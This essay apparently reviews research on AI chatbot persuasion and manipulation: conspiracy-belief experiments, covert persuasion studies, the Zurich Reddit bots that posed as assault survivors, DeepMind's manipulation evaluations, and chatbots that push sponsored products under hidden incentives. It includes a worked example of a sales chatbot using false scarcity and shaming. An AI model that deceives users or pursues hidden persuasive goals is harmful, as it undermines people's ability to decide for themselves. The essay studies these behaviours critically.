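Conspiracy theories offer a way to test whether truth has any natural advantage. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in Science in 2024 that a conversation with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held. Many readers took this as a sign that facts would eventually prevail. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether a chatbot could also increase such beliefs. More than 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy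 theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for it or against it. A version of the model whose safeguards the team had removed was as good at raising belief as at lowering it. The standard version gave very similar results, so OpenAI's safeguards did little here. Participants also rated the bot that promoted the conspiracy more highly than the one that argued against it.

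This is hard to reconcile with the optimistic reading of the earlier debunking work. It suggests that people respond to whatever sounds like evidence, and that a capable model can produce it for either side. Stafford's point still holds in a weaker form, since the people who came to believe in a conspiracy were responding to apparent reasons, but their information was bad and they had no quick way to find that out.

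More encouragingly, the same experiments found that a second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected what it had said, reversed the new beliefs. And when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A false theory is much harder to defend with true statements, so truth did have an advantage under this one condition. The American voter experiments show that such an instruction doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a propagandist has no reason to give it. But a company that runs a public chatbot could build the instruction in for everyone who uses the company's own version.

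## Whether the effects carry over to daily life

The participants in these experiments talked with a persuasive chatbot because researchers paid them to. Most people use chatbots for other things, such as fixing a spreadsheet or planning a meal, and may not bring up politics for weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under those conditions in a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the user's existing view of that policy, without making its purpose plain. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

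Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The result of the open conversation suggests that the participants were not unusually hard to persuade and that opinions on this policy could change. If answers had an SD of 30 points on a 100-point scale, the effect of 0.36 SD would be about 11 points, which is in the range that survey experiments have found. The hidden effect may be zero, because with equal groups of about 1,050 people, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.04 SD, although adjusting for people's earlier opinions makes the estimate more precise.

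### Weak persuasion or rare exposure

Such a small effect could mean that the hidden arguments were weak or that users rarely mentioned the policy.

If the 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the first group, as is usual in field experiments, it includes people who never raised the subject. The 0.36 SD effect of an open conversation is about 11 times as large. Kalla's result could therefore mean that the policy came up with only one user in 11 and the hidden arguments worked as well as an open conversation, or that it came up with every user and the hidden arguments were about one-eleventh as effective. Anything in between is also possible. For example, the policy could have come up with half the users, and the hidden arguments could have moved each of them by 0.068 SD.

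Counting the conversations in which the policy came up would narrow the range but not settle the question. People who bring up an economic policy with a chatbot probably care about it more than others do, and may be harder to persuade. A cleaner test would randomly vary how often the chatbot itself raised the subject.

The open conversation also benefited from coming last, when some of the hidden arguments were already weeks old. But even if its effect had faded as much as that of the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study did in a month, it would still have been about 0.14 SD, so fading explains only part of the gap.

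Hidden arguments are also probably weaker. A chatbot answering a question about mortgage rates can slip in a remark about economic policy, but it can't present a lot of evidence, as the most persuasive laboratory chatbots did, without making the attempt to persuade obvious.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for a chatbot that argues for a single policy only when the conversation turns to it. It is less clear for a chatbot that steers the conversation to its subject, or for subjects that people bring up every day, such as their health or their marriage. If lack of exposure limited the effect of Kalla's chatbot, the effect could be much larger in those cases.

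### The arithmetic of mass influence

For a campaign that wants to win votes through conversations, the calculation is

votes gained = voters × share reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Laboratory studies estimate the last two terms. Figures for the share reached come from American campaigns that sent voters AI-written text messages in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and that about 400 recipients, or 1.7 percent, had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, a little more than 1 percent. A partner at the firm said that 10 to 20 percent of those who reply continue the conversation for at least an hour, far longer than any laboratory conversation, though he has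 an interest in reporting high engagement.

Take an imaginary state with 2 million voters, and suppose that a campaign texts all of them and gets Parsi's response rate. The other two numbers are purely illustrative. Each conversation raises the candidate's share of the vote by 3 percentage points among the people who have it, and 40 percent of that effect lasts until election day. Then

2,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 408 votes

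This is about 0.02 percent of the electorate. To gain one percentage point, or 20,000 votes, the campaign would need conversations with about 1.67 million people, or five in every six voters. A chatbot twice as persuasive would bring the total to only 816 votes.

The result changes if people come to the chatbot by themselves. Suppose that 30 percent of the same voters use one company's assistant, and that the company secretly makes it favour a candidate whenever the race comes up. As an illustration, take Kalla's 1 percentage point as the effect on votes, although he measured opinions on a policy. That figure already reflects how often the subject arose and how much of the effect faded within the eight weeks, so only the reach remains to be multiplied in:

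2,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 6,000 votes

That is 0.3 percent of the electorate, enough to decide a close race and almost 15 times the effect of the text messages. The estimate is probably too high, because Kalla's chatbot always argued against the user's view, while many of a partisan assistant's conversations would be with people who already agreed with it. And if Kalla's true effect is zero, this effect is zero too. But a shift too small to matter in an experiment can matter in an election if one company reaches enough people.

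Neither calculation shows that an opinion becomes a vote, and David Rand gave the same warning about his own election experiments in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports later experiments that also measured political behaviour and found sizable effects on it. But researchers arranged the conversations in those experiments, so the share of participants reached was 100 percent by design.

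### The sceptics on attention and missing effects

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (September 2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the laboratory results. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder. He compares a shift of about 10 points on a 100-point scale to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

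Simon cites a cost estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that supports his argument better than the joke does. They estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A chatbot can write messages for almost nothing, but the total saving is only a quarter to a half because most of the money evidently goes on finding people who will listen. Still, a campaign that can persuade up to twice as many voters on the same budget has a real advantage.

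In November, Karthik Tadepalli went further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working. He finds no evidence of this and concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. The question interests him partly because persuasion is a "fuzzy" task, one with no easily checked right answer. If AI systems do very well on such a task in tests but achieve little outside them, the same may be true of other fuzzy tasks, such as research.

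Tadepalli's flat "no" is stronger than his evidence allows. The 408 votes in the example above would not be noticeable in any election result, even though each conversation works about as well as in the laboratory. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence that chatbots have not had mass influence so far, but it says little about how well they argue once someone is listening. Tadepalli could reply that getting people to listen is part of persuasion, and that a truly superhuman persuader would get more than 1.7 percent of them to write back. That is a fair point, and probably his main disagreement with those who take the laboratory studies at face value. It is also early to judge, since Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns still seemed to be experimenting with the technology.

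Kalla's paper, which appeared eight days after Tadepalli's post, gives the sceptics stronger evidence because a randomised experiment can detect effects that would not show up in election results.

### Influence that people do not notice

One reply to the sceptics is that nobody would notice a hidden influence even if it worked. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this on professionals, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Fifty analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices, each between two defensible options, such as which measure of productivity to use. The analysts did not know that a coin toss had decided which option their agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence favoured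 the other one.

The analysts chose their agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Those who already held a view before consulting the agent switched in 60 percent of cases when it disagreed with them and in 6 percent when it agreed. Afterwards, 52 percent of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. While 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments at least once, only 15 percent said where they got them.

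Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and the researchers warn that the agents may have less influence in ordinary work. Even in the study, they had less influence on the final question of whether to expand the programme. Among analysts whose agent favoured expansion, 54 percent recommended it, compared with 36 percent of those whose agent opposed it. With only 50 people, this gap could be due to chance.

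Advertising offers a similar test. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026) describes a study that gave 179 people everyday online tasks and one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one labelled its sponsored suggestions, and one wove advertisements into its answers without disclosing them. The study concluded that a typical user probably wouldn't notice the undisclosed advertisements. In two preregistered experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an e-book from a large catalogue using either a search engine or a chatbot. The participants didn't know that the researchers were promoting a fifth of the products. Chatbots that argued for those books led clearly more people to choose them than prominent placement alone did, including when the researchers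 told the chatbots to hide their intent.

Hidden influence worked well in these experiments and badly in Kalla's. A likely reason is that the analysts and book buyers had asked for help with the decision the chatbot was meant to influence, so they were certain to be exposed to the influence attempt. Probably few of them had strong views on productivity measures or on a book they had never heard of. Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy, and most were presumably asking about something else. His finding may not carry over to purchases, technical decisions at work, or a local election where the voter knows none of the candidates.

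The way people use AI is also changing. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 percent of American adults had used AI for election-related information. The range is wide because the surveys asked in different ways. In addition, 65 percent at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search engines, though many of them never went looking for a chatbot's opinion. People who grow attached to a chatbot may talk with it every day, which would also give it more chances to influence them.

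The Princeton team tested what answers these people get when they ask about an election. In the last days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension put the same questions to each person's own ChatGPT account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. The team repeated the questions because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, and it had to separate that variation from the effect of memory. Two AI models from different companies then rated the slant of each answer without being shown whether it had used memory.

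With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 of the answers' standard deviation. On a seven-point scale, 19 percent of answers with memory were at least one point closer to the user's party, and 14 percent were at least one point further away. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. If these answers influence anyone, they probably confirm what people already think. The team measured only the answers, so the effect on users remains unknown.

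A week after the election, the team repeated the audit with 167 users, this time asking ChatGPT whom they should have voted for. ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). Before the election, 78 percent of answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. The past-tense wording of the questions may explain part of the change, but the loss of the citations suggests that OpenAI had treated the election as a special case and then stopped. A company that can make its chatbot more reticent for a few weeks in this way could also make it more willing to recommend candidates.

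### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView who had not agreed to take part. On this Reddit forum, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who finds a reply convincing awards its author a "delta". Over about four months, AI accounts posing as ordinary members posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

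According to the study documents, bots that tailored their arguments to the user's posting history succeeded 18 percent of the time and generic bots 17 percent, compared with about 3 percent for human commenters. Dividing 137 by 1,783 gives just under 8 percent, so the researchers must have calculated the higher rates on a narrower set of cases. Even 8 percent is well above the human figure. Tailoring the arguments seems to have added little, as in most of the laboratory studies.

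These numbers are unusual because they come from real arguments with people who did not know they were in an experiment. But r/ChangeMyView is among the most favourable places on the internet for persuasion, since everyone who posts there has asked to be challenged. Users can also award a delta for an argument that gives them pause without changing their mind, and nobody checked what they believed a month later. The human baseline includes hurried replies. The experiment therefore supports the view that chatbots argue well when someone is paying attention, but it does not address Simon's doubts about attention.

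The bots also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault in a discussion of sexual violence, and another said it had worked as a surrogate mother. Others posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans. They were deceiving people as well as persuading them, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the false identities.

The moderators called the experiment "unethical psychological manipulation". Their rules prohibit undisclosed bots, and the researchers contacted the moderators only after collecting the data, apparently because they expected a refusal. The researchers said they had checked every comment for problematic content, yet one of the bots argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers scrapped the study after the backlash.

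The researchers can argue that secrecy made the experiment realistic, and that people with worse motives can run the same bots without telling anyone. But someone who describes an assault to a supposed fellow survivor has a strong claim to a human listener, and the researchers could have kept the experiment secret without having bots pose as survivors. Kalla's design was less realistic in one way, because his participants had joined a study, but it shows that researchers can test hidden persuasion without using strangers who never signed up.

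### Foreign campaigns and the 2026 midterms

Several governments have also used AI in covert campaigns, without the consent of the people targeted. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported on a campaign linked to Iran that had published about 100 articles under invented writers' names since July 2025. Most were about relations between the US and Iran, not the midterms. The security firm Alethea described a round of the Russian operation Doppelgänger that targeted American, Israeli and French politics with more than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts on X. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* collected these reports along with one from the network analysis firm Graphika, which found that three China-linked groups of accounts drew attention mostly from within their own circles.

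This evidence shows what was posted, but little about how many Americans read the posts and nothing about whether anyone changed their mind. The Graphika finding is relevant to the audience, and it fits the sceptics' view that producing text cheaply does not attract readers. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that some operations may have gone unnoticed, which is true but isn't evidence of an effect.

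Campaigns inside the US used AI much more openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-generated ads and estimated that more than $187 million was spent on them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). In Michigan, Mike Rogers put out an ad that showed his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, plotting inside a Trojan horse, but El-Sayed won. A programmer in Dallas told the reporters he remembered thinking such ads were clearly fake but could not recall what was in them.

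The headline's judgment comes from analysts and strategists, not from a comparison between voters who saw the ads and similar voters who did not. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Without the ads, the losing candidates might have lost by more, or by less if voters found the ads manipulative, and the election result can't show which. The result is also weak evidence about chatbots, since a video with AI-generated pictures is still a one-way advertisement.

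*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 fact checks by the British charity Full Fact of content that may have involved AI. People in the UK had seen this content tens of millions of times. The fact checks were unequivocal about AI's role in only 33 cases. Using a model of how false claims lead to harm, the team judged that 46 of the items had a substantive potential for harm, such as social unrest or financial loss, and that 66 had little or none, in 24 cases because too few people had believed the claim. These are careful judgements about what could happen, and the view counts are evidence of exposure, but the team did not measure people's opinions before and after they saw the content.

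Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told CNA that a slow loss of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than any effect on votes, because the existence of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence as invented. This harm could occur even if nobody believed a fake. Measuring it would take years, and researchers depend on social media companies for much of the data.

The effect of campaign chatbots on votes would be easier to establish. A firm with 35,000 conversations could randomly give half of the people who reply a chatbot that argues for the candidate, and the other half one that only answers questions. If nearly all of them answered a poll after election day, the firm could detect a difference in reported votes of about one and a half percentage points. Comparing everyone who got a text with everyone who didn't would not reveal the effect, because so few people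 reply.

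## Exploiting biases, fear and guilt

Most chatbots in the experiments so far tried to change people's minds with facts or claims that sounded like facts. The New York Times essay described a different danger, an intelligence that exploits human weaknesses with "superhuman efficiency". This is harder to test than persuasion in general because a message that frightens or hurries people usually also gives them reasons. Researchers have to work out whether the pressure or the reasons had the effect.

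### How a chatbot could sell a vacuum cleaner

Suppose Daniel asks an online shop's chatbot for a vacuum cleaner for a small flat and says he wants to spend about £120. He doesn't know that the shop has told the chatbot to sell a £249 model with a higher profit margin.

The chatbot begins by describing the best vacuum cleaner on the site, which costs £599. Daniel has no intention of buying it, but £249 now looks moderate. This is anchoring, the pull of the first number one hears. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes it as one of the most robust and widely replicated findings about human decisions. One explanation is that people start from the number they heard, adjust it, and stop too early. Psychologists can measure the pull by giving two groups different anchors:

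anchoring index = (typical answer after the high anchor − typical answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If shoppers who first hear £599 would typically pay £240, and shoppers who first hear £99 would typically pay £140, the index is 100/500 = 0.2. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means people's answers moved as far as the anchor did.

Daniel says he will think about it. The chatbot replies that only two are left at this price, although the shop has 400 in its warehouse. This false scarcity makes waiting feel like a loss, so Daniel doesn't take the evening he might have spent comparing prices. When he mentions his budget again, the chatbot tells him, without any figures to support it, that most people who care about a healthy home spend a little more. Daniel can't check what other people buy, and sticking to £120 would make him feel like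 someone who doesn't care about his home, so he buys the £249 model.

A human salesperson could do all of this, and some of it is ordinary selling. If the shop really had only two left, Daniel would want to know. If most owners of small flats chose the £249 model because the cheaper one clogs, that would be a good reason to consider it. The chatbot's claims about stock and other customers are manipulative because they are false and because they work by hurrying or shaming Daniel. The anchor is harder to judge, since everything the chatbot said about the £599 model was true. It is manipulative if the chatbot mentioned that model only to make £249 look cheap, but nobody could tell that from the conversation alone.

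Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, draw a similar line. They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On their view, the chatbot wronged Daniel by interfering with his ability to decide, even if he is delighted with his vacuum cleaner.

### Nine experiments at Google DeepMind

Akbulut and most of her co-authors work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In March 2026 they published nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 participants in total. Each experiment covered one of three subjects (public policy, finance or health) in one of three countries (the UK, the US or India), so that every combination was tested.

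Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions. In the explicit steering condition, participants talked with a chatbot that had secret instructions to persuade them of one side and to use specific manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit steering condition, the chatbot had the same kind of secret goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. Both kinds of conversation lasted at least five rounds. The control group instead read a set of on-screen cards that also favoured one side.

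In the policy experiments, people discussed questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, for example a fast-acting sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if someone who began on the opposing side crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as strengthened if someone who began neutral or on the favoured side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. Participants could then back their opinion with money by donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, investing a small extra bonus in the plan they had just made, or giving up part of their bonus for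 a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, but told participants this only at the end.

The appendices contain the number of people behind each result, which makes it possible to calculate percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
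| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The main text gives these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. The largest is 4.76, for strengthened beliefs in finance under explicit steering. In that group, 316 people strengthened their preference and 328 did not, for odds of 316/328, or 0.96. In the card group, 99 did and 489 did not, for odds of 0.20. The odds were therefore 4.76 times as high with explicit steering, but the share of people who strengthened their preference was 2.9 times as high (49 percent, compared with 17 percent in the card group).

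The chatbots had less effect on what people did with their money. Finance was the only area where the difference from the card group was too large to put down to chance, and investing the bonus was not clearly a bad decision. The $1 stake could double, stay the same or fall by half, so it would return about $1.17 on average if those outcomes were equally likely. In the policy experiments, 39 to 40 percent of people who had talked with a chatbot were willing to sign a petition supporting its position, compared with 34 percent of the card group, and this difference was probably real.

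Compared with the British and American samples, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health, but more likely to take the actions that followed from those beliefs. Test results from one country may therefore be a poor guide to results in another.

### Eight manipulative cues

The outcomes are measures of efficacy. To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues in the chatbot's replies:

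- making people feel guilty
- exaggerating or inventing dangers to frighten them
- maligning another group of people
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around them, such as the news media
- casting doubt on their own memory or perception
- making false promises
- pressing them to conform to what others do
- inventing urgency or scarcity

The false scarcity and social pressure that the chatbot used on Daniel would count, but the anchor would not, because anchoring is not on the list. A model could therefore exploit one of the best-established biases in psychology and still get a perfect score for propensity.

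In the policy experiments, the only ones in which the team counted cues, at least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. The commonest were appeals to fear, maligning other groups, and appeals to guilt. A rate of 8.8 percent sounds low, but participants received at least five replies. If every reply had the same independent chance of containing a cue, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be

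1 − (1 − 0.088)^5 ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent. Under explicit steering it would be about 84 percent. The real figures are probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in some conversations and be absent from others.

Gemini had a secret goal even under non-explicit steering, so the 8.8 percent figure doesn't measure how often it manipulates people without one. The team came closest to measuring that with simulated users, which were language models playing the part of participants. When the researchers told the chatbot only to help these users reach a decision, 1.9 percent of its replies contained a cue. When they gave it a secret goal but no instruction to manipulate, the rate was 22.3 percent.

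The researchers used another language model as a judge to produce all these counts. Its verdicts matched those of outside experts about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but matched those of human raters only 57 percent of the time on a set of difficult cases. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is large enough that it would remain even if the judge made many mistakes, but a rate of 1.9 percent could be largely due to such mistakes.

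### Why more cues did not mean more influence

In the policy experiments, cues were more than three times as common under explicit steering as under non-explicit steering, but none of the four outcomes differed clearly between the two conditions.

Appeals to fear or guilt may put people off. Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's side in conversations that contained these appeals, and more likely to do so in conversations where the chatbot maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. But these are correlations, and the causal direction is unclear. A chatbot may turn to guilt because its arguments have already failed. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many combinations of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

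Another likely reason is that the conversations were mostly similar. Even under explicit steering, about 70 percent of replies contained no cue, so participants in both groups mostly read arguments. The DeepMind team didn't report claim density, which may have mattered more than the cues, as it seemed to in the political experiments.

The instruction to manipulate sometimes helped. Explicit steering was clearly better than the other kind in three of the twelve comparisons across the three subjects. It strengthened more beliefs in finance (49 against 42 percent), and in health it flipped more beliefs (55 against 41 percent) and strengthened more (59 against 50 percent). Nobody counted cues in those conversations, so we don't know whether the cues made the difference.

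Health was also the only subject in which a chatbot did worse than the cards. The team suggests that Gemini's safety training made it cautious about medical topics, so it repeated the information in its instructions. Participants' ratings support this. Under non-explicit steering, they rated the health chatbot 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive. Under explicit steering, its knowledge rating rose to 3.3. The explicitly steered health chatbot may have persuaded more people because it was a better conversation partner, whether or not it manipulated them.

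The health cards were also unusually persuasive, which made them harder for the chatbot to outperform. The policy cards summarised arguments and the finance cards summarised analysts' views, but the health cards contained enthusiastic or disappointed reviews from invented users, which exert some social influence of their own. One reviewer said that a sleeping tablet had knocked her out in 15 minutes.

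The main limit of the experiments is that they don't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and explain that either one may change a belief. The chatbot also differed from the cards it was compared with in other ways, since a chatbot answers questions, explains what a fund invests in, and keeps people reading for longer. These differences could account for most of the jump from 17 to 49 percent in finance. To isolate manipulation, researchers would have to give two groups the same chatbot with the same facts and add the guilt or false urgency for only one of them.

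### Advice from a chatbot with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, used choices that had a best answer, unlike the DeepMind experiments, where no option was clearly wrong because reasonable people can prefer a risky fund or oppose facial recognition. Some of their 233 participants imagined making purchases, such as a fitness tracker within a stated budget. Others imagined dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend.

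Participants rated four options for each problem before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. In the fitness tracker problem, one option met the buyer's needs. The others were a suspiciously cheap tracker available only by pre-order, one with costly extras that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that would cost more over time. In the emotional problems, the best option was to work on the problem and seek support, and the alternatives were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

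A neutral version of the chatbot tried to help. A manipulative version had a hidden target, and its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one bad option, 50 for another and none for the best. A third version had the same target and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

Participants made harmful shifts in about 62 percent of the financial decisions with the manipulative chatbot and 60 percent with the chatbot that had the tactics list. The rate was much lower with the neutral chatbot, though Sabour and colleagues give it as 28 percent in their results section and 36 percent in their abstract. In the emotional problems, the rate was 42 percent with either of the first two chatbots and 13 percent with the neutral one. The neutral chatbot also helped people find the best product, improving 32 percent of financial decisions compared with about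 5 percent for the other two.

These rates have limitations. The study counted a switch from one bad option to another as harmful, even if the new one was no worse. The purchases were also imaginary, so nobody lost money by trusting the chatbot. Each combination of chatbot and type of problem had only about 39 people.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough and that textbook tactics add little. The first claim is well supported. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the version without the list of tactics was still told to think about the user's emotions and the vulnerabilities linked to the user's personality, which it knew from a questionnaire, before choosing a strategy. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o could look for weak spots without a list of tactics, but not whether exploiting them worked better than leaving them alone.

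The version with the list tended to use pleasant tactics. In emotional conversations, 46 percent of its replies were meant to make the user feel good and only 5 percent used guilt. False urgency appeared in only 3 percent of its replies in financial conversations. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that fear and guilt were among the most common cues, but the results depend heavily on which tactics researchers count, and DeepMind's list of eight has no entry for charm or flattery.

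The tactics also seem to have made the chatbot's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial groups, 29 percent of people who talked with the version with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted, compared with 13 percent for the version without it. Even so, 79 percent of them called it helpful.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied conversations closer to everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the UK and the US choose a question, such as "Should I start investing?" or "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to", and discuss it with GPT-4o. In four of the six groups, the chatbot had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The incentive could be harmful, such as making lonely users depend on the chatbot, or good for the user. Half of the chatbots also had a profile of the participant.

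On average, people's agreement with a related statement changed by about 16 points out of 100. This average counts shifts away from the chatbot's view as well as toward it, and it includes the groups without a hidden incentive. The typical person's agreement hardly changed.

The result most relevant to manipulation is that people in the groups with harmful incentives had 2.01 times the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief, though Shen and colleagues don't specify which groups they were compared with. The researchers describe these people as twice as likely to shift, which overstates the difference unless such shifts were rare.

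The team also ran manipulation-detection methods from four earlier projects on all the conversations, to test whether they could predict how far people's beliefs moved. Scores for tactics and dishonesty were almost unrelated to the size of the change. A general rating of persuasiveness did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14, or about 2 percent of the variation. This result fits the DeepMind finding that propensity is a poor guide to efficacy, and it came from different conversations with a different company's model.

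Poor measurement could explain part of it. Two trained people who labelled the tactics in a sample of these conversations agreed only 55 percent of the time, and a noisy label can't correlate strongly with anything. Language models that were given the whole conversation predicted the final rating much better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. However, they were also given each person's initial rating, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. The conversations also included the participants' replies, in which people may have said that they agreed.

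### Sponsored books

Hidden incentives already have an obvious commercial use. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. In the e-book experiments described earlier, a randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

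In one study, chatbots led many more people to choose sponsored books than a search engine did, but only when instructed to persuade them. When the search engine listed sponsored books first, 22 percent of participants chose one. When a chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally, 27 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored books, 61 percent did. Results did not clearly differ among the five models, which came from American and Chinese companies.

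A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning did not clearly reduce the share of participants who chose a sponsored book, which was still 56 percent. When the chatbot had to hide its intent, 41 percent chose one, still well above the share with the search engine, and only 15 percent noticed any bias.

Salvi and colleagues then examined how the chatbots had sold the sponsored books. The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book highly and often explained why it suited this particular reader. They rarely made things up. How they treated the other books best predicted a sale. They added doubts and caveats about those books, or described them flatly in a sentence or two. On average, the description of a sponsored book was 67 words longer than that of another book.

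As in the DeepMind studies, these are associations, because the chatbots picked their own tactics. They may have criticised rival books more when a customer was already leaning towards the sponsored one. Still, selective neglect would be very hard to regulate by checking for lies, because every sentence about every book could be true and the customer would still have a distorted picture. Such neglect also involves no fear or guilt, so a count of the eight DeepMind cues would mostly miss it.

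How much the customers lost is less clear. The sponsored books came from the same lists of popular titles as the other books and were relevant to what people had asked for. When the researchers offered to swap the book for $1, between 30 and 39 percent of participants kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But more than 60 percent preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. Most of them evidently didn't care much which book they had chosen, and people with weak preferences are easy to steer, so the same chatbot might have far less success influencing the choice of a car or a pension.

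After participants learned which books had been sponsored, about 5 percent of those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot gave up the book. Nearly everyone else kept to their original decision.

### Does exploiting a bias work better than arguing?

None of these studies shows that manipulation works better than honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues come closest, with the three comparisons in which the instruction to manipulate helped. But the model without that instruction still used some manipulative cues, and it was also told not to deceive, so the difference could come from the other model's freedom to make things up. Sabour and colleagues compared two manipulative chatbots with each other and with one that had no sales goal. Salvi and colleagues had no group in which a chatbot recommended the sponsored books while describing the alternatives fairly. In the political experiments,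 the instruction to give facts and evidence worked better than several psychological techniques, but most of those techniques were respectable, such as listening without judging.

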